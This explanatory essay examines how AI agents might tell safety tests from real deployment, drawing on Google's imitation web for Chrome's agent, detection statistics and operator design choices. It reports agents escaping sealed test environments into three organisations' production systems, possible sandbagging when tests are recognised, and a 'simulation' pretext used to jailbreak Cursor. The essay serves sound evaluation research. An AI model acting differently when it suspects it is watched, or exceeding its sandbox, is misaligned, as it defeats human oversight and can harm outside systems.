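Chrome's *auto browse* feature uses an agent to visit websites and fill in forms for a user. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* (November 2026) describes an imitation of the web on which Google tests this agent. Google uses an imitation because the real web changes constantly and an agent could do harm there. Google also wants every test to start from the same clean state, which it can't arrange on other people's websites.

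Suppose the agent's task in a test is to download a podcast episode from the user's YouTube account. The instructions contain no web address, so the agent works out YouTube's real address and opens it in Chrome inside a gVisor sandbox. The sandbox redirects the connection to a local proxy, which returns an imitation page.

Google's proxy, like Docker's, generates its own certificate for each site, signed by a private certificate authority that the sandboxed Chrome browser trusts. Chrome therefore shows the agent an ordinary page at the expected address instead of a warning.

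AI agents build most of the imitation sites. A person first describes what users should be able to do. A shop, for example, might need discount codes, a cart that keeps its contents and a checkout with several steps. One agent then writes a specification, another writes the code, and others click through the pages, examine screenshots and report faults.

Google designed these features to replace details that would reveal a test:

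| Detail that suggests a test | Google's replacement |
|---|---|
| A shared test domain for all imitation sites | Each site's real address |
| A prompt that sends the agent to a test address | An ordinary request, from which the agent infers the address |
| Static or half-finished pages | Interactive sites that remember what the visitor did |
| An extra parameter in the address that selects an attack | An attack ID in a request header, which doesn't appear in the address |

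Google's engineers hide malicious instructions in pages to see whether the agent obeys them, and they originally used the parameter to choose the attack. Their imitation of the internet was otherwise careful, but according to Mediasat's *Google built an isolated internet to test Chrome’s AI agents* (2026), models often identified the test from this parameter.

Google's imitation web, with thousands of simulated sites, is much larger than earlier ones. *REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, has replicas of 11 popular websites. But an imitation YouTube can't contain all of the real site's videos, and an agent might look for one it remembers and find it missing. An agent with a shell has more ways to check than one that can only view pages. For example, it could notice that the same private authority had signed every site's certificate.

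Google hasn't disclosed how often its agent passes these tests, as the Hindi-language news site Live Hindustan points out. Outsiders therefore can't judge how the imitation affects the results. *WARP*, a study of safety tests for browser agents, offers some related evidence. It added an explicit sign of evaluation to DoomArena, a benchmark of attacks like Google's, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell by 10.9 percentage points. An unrelated addition of the same length had no such effect.

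*WARP* also introduces more realistic tasks, on which 80.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 22.3% on the original DoomArena. Realism probably accounts for only part of this difference, because *WARP* also adapts its attacks and aims to make the tasks challenging. The experiment with the added sign is better evidence of the effect of awareness because it changed much less of the setup.

### Measuring how close a test comes

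The standard measure of how far two situations differ is the *total variation distance*. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For tests and deployments, this equals

total variation distance = ½ × sum of |share of tests − share of deployments| over all possible observations

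The distance is 0 if every observation is equally common in both, and 1 if nothing that an agent sees in a test ever occurs in deployment. If tests and deployments are equally likely to begin with, an agent does best by choosing whichever makes its observations more probable. Its accuracy is then

best possible accuracy = (1 + total variation distance) ÷ 2

When the distance is 0.1, the best possible accuracy is 55%, slightly better than guessing. In the example of the deleted company name, 0% of test machines and 60% of deployed machines have a name, while 100% and 40% have none. The differences add up to 1.2, and the distance is half of that, 0.6, so the best possible accuracy is 80%. The best possible accuracy was 50% before the testers deleted the name.

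A few tests can be obvious even when the average is low. If 10% of tests contain an evaluation body's name, no deployments do, and everything else is the same, the distance between tests and deployments is only 0.1. But an agent that finds the name can be certain it is in a test.

The total variation distance between tests and deployment also limits how much an agent's behavior can differ between them. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) gives the general result that the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 differs between two distributions by at most their total variation distance. If an agent acts unsafely in 2% of tests and the distance is 0.1, its rate in deployment can't exceed 12%. This bound holds only if the distance covers everything that can affect the agent's behavior, including the task. The bound is also weak for serious failures, since an agent that never acted unsafely in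 tests could still do so in up to 10% of deployment cases.

An agent with a shell can collect more observations, which may increase the distance. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026), a paper about detecting whether someone has tampered with a deployed model, proves that the distance for N independent observations is at most N times the distance for one. So if the distance for one is zero, it stays zero however many observations the agent makes.

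Suppose that independent clues each appear in 55% of tests and 45% of deployments. An agent could then tell tests from deployments with 55% accuracy using one clue, about 62% using ten, and about 84% using a hundred. Small differences can therefore become useful to an agent that collects many clues, but only if the clues don't share a cause.

Nobody can calculate the full distance for a real machine, because there are too many possible observations. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) estimates it by sorting tasks into a fixed set of categories and comparing how common each category is. Differences within a category don't affect the estimate. For example, if testers sorted tasks only by programming language, they would miss that every test used placeholder names.

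A discriminator's accuracy sets a lower limit on the distance. If it judges single sessions, half of them tests, and is right 65% of the time, the distance must be at least 0.3. If it does no better than guessing, the distance could still be anything from 0 to 1, because a better discriminator might use differences the first one missed. For example, the models in *EvalDetectBench* differed in how well they recognised the same tests, so a tester who used only the weakest would have underestimated how easy the tests were to recognise.

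OpenAI's 49.5% result has the same limitation. It shows that one discriminator, based on GPT-5.4, couldn't tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. The result is more convincing because OpenAI tried to strengthen the discriminator as it improved the simulator. But a newer model might still find a difference, and an agent could run further commands instead of only reading a finished session.

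The choice of transcripts can also distort the result. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) adds simulated continuations to real sessions and compares both parts with 30 other real sessions. Ten of those 30 contain misbehavior, so that a judge can't simply treat misbehavior as a sign of a test. The researchers focus on the difference in win rate between the original session and its continuation, so that they don't blame the simulation when a real but unusual session seems unrealistic.

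### Whether a shell ends an agent's ignorance

A shell lets an agent choose what to read. This suggests a general argument that no operator can keep such an agent ignorant of its deployment context:

1. The agent needs true facts about its environment to do its work.
2. True facts are correlated with who runs the agent and why.
3. The agent can combine these facts.
4. An operator can remove only the clues it knows about.

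*Evasive Intelligence* comes close to this conclusion by warning that an agent can use any observable information to infer that it is being overseen. Other researchers provide evidence for the individual premises.

Many tasks require only facts that are consistent with one another. Google's agents, for example, can fill a cart in a shop that doesn't exist. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's work on replays, does support the premise that agents need true facts. It notes that a typical agent session can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on or change things outside the conversation. An agent that repairs a customer's live server needs the truth about that server, although it probably doesn't need to know which employee rented it.

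*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that even a weak correlation matters, because an agent can behave differently in tests without identifying them with certainty. A systematic difference in prompt structure may be enough. However, a weak correlation limits how much the agent's behavior can differ between tests and real work. A fact can also identify the operator without revealing whether the agent is being tested. If the bank mentioned earlier uses the same machines for tests and real work, its name on those machines has a likelihood ratio of 1.

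OpenClaw's identification of AISI is good evidence that agents can combine facts. But reasoning can't extract more information than the clues contain, and an agent can combine them badly, as Mythos 5 did when it linked two strangers to its exercise. Operators shouldn't count on such mistakes, since newer models may make fewer of them and a wrong conclusion can itself cause harm.

Deleting clues is unreliable because operators may not know all of them. Google's engineers built their own test system and still put a revealing parameter in its addresses. Unknown clues matter much less if an operator runs tests with the production image, harness and network, because those clues are then the same in testing and production.

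Some differences between tests and real use will remain, because testers prevent irreversible actions and often choose unusual tasks. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* accepts that suspicion caused by the task may be unavoidable. Even if an operator made the test machine identical to the one used in deployment, the test could still require a task that no customer has requested yet.

An operator that gives an agent a shell and useful network access should therefore expect the agent to be able to find out who runs it. This doesn't mean the agent can always recognise a test, because that depends on differences between tests and deployment that the operator can partly control.

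### Withholding facts or supplying them

Operators also have to decide which facts they want an agent to know. *Evasive Intelligence* favors caution about tools and rich environments because of what an agent could infer from them. AISI adds that an informed agent could find weaknesses to exploit, or could do badly in a test to appear less capable.

The case for giving agents accurate facts about their environment rests on what they have done when given false ones. Anthropic's models were told in their prompt that there was no internet access, but they gained access to three organisations' production systems from test environments that should have been sealed. An agent can't properly weigh the harm of an action if it wrongly believes the action has no real effects.

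Knowing that the internet is real isn't always enough for an agent. iTnews reports that in AISI's test, Mythos 5 decided that GitHub was probably real but apparently still thought the developers there were part of the exercise. It also needed to know which people and systems it was allowed to affect.

The facts an agent needs to behave well are mostly different from those that could do considerable damage if they leaked. It needs to know which systems it may change, who gave permission and how to stop. It rarely needs sensitive details such as an employee's name or a list of the organisation's other projects. An operator can supply what the agent needs and withhold the rest.

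The main conflict between honesty and testing is over whether the agent's actions have real effects. A test of how an agent behaves when it believes the consequences are real may depend on the agent not knowing that they aren't. The tester can still avoid a false statement by using the same instruction in tests and deployment, for example that the agent may act only on the listed systems and must treat all others as real and off limits. Because the wording is the same in both, it doesn't reveal whether the agent is being tested. The instruction also protects outsiders if the test environment has an unexpected internet connection, as long as the list is correct and the agent obeys the instruction.

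Such an instruction would also help against people who lie about the environment. Mediasat reports that a hacking group called Aur0ra kept telling the coding agent Cursor that the malicious operations were only a simulation. An agent that lowers its standards whenever someone mentions a simulation is easy to misuse. Requiring proof that the person controls the systems would make it safer.

Testers have less reason to hide that a cyber exercise is a test, because its purpose is to measure what a model can do. They can truthfully tell the model that the listed machines are simulated and that anything else may be real. They would then have to check separately whether the model deliberately underperformed because it knew it was being tested.
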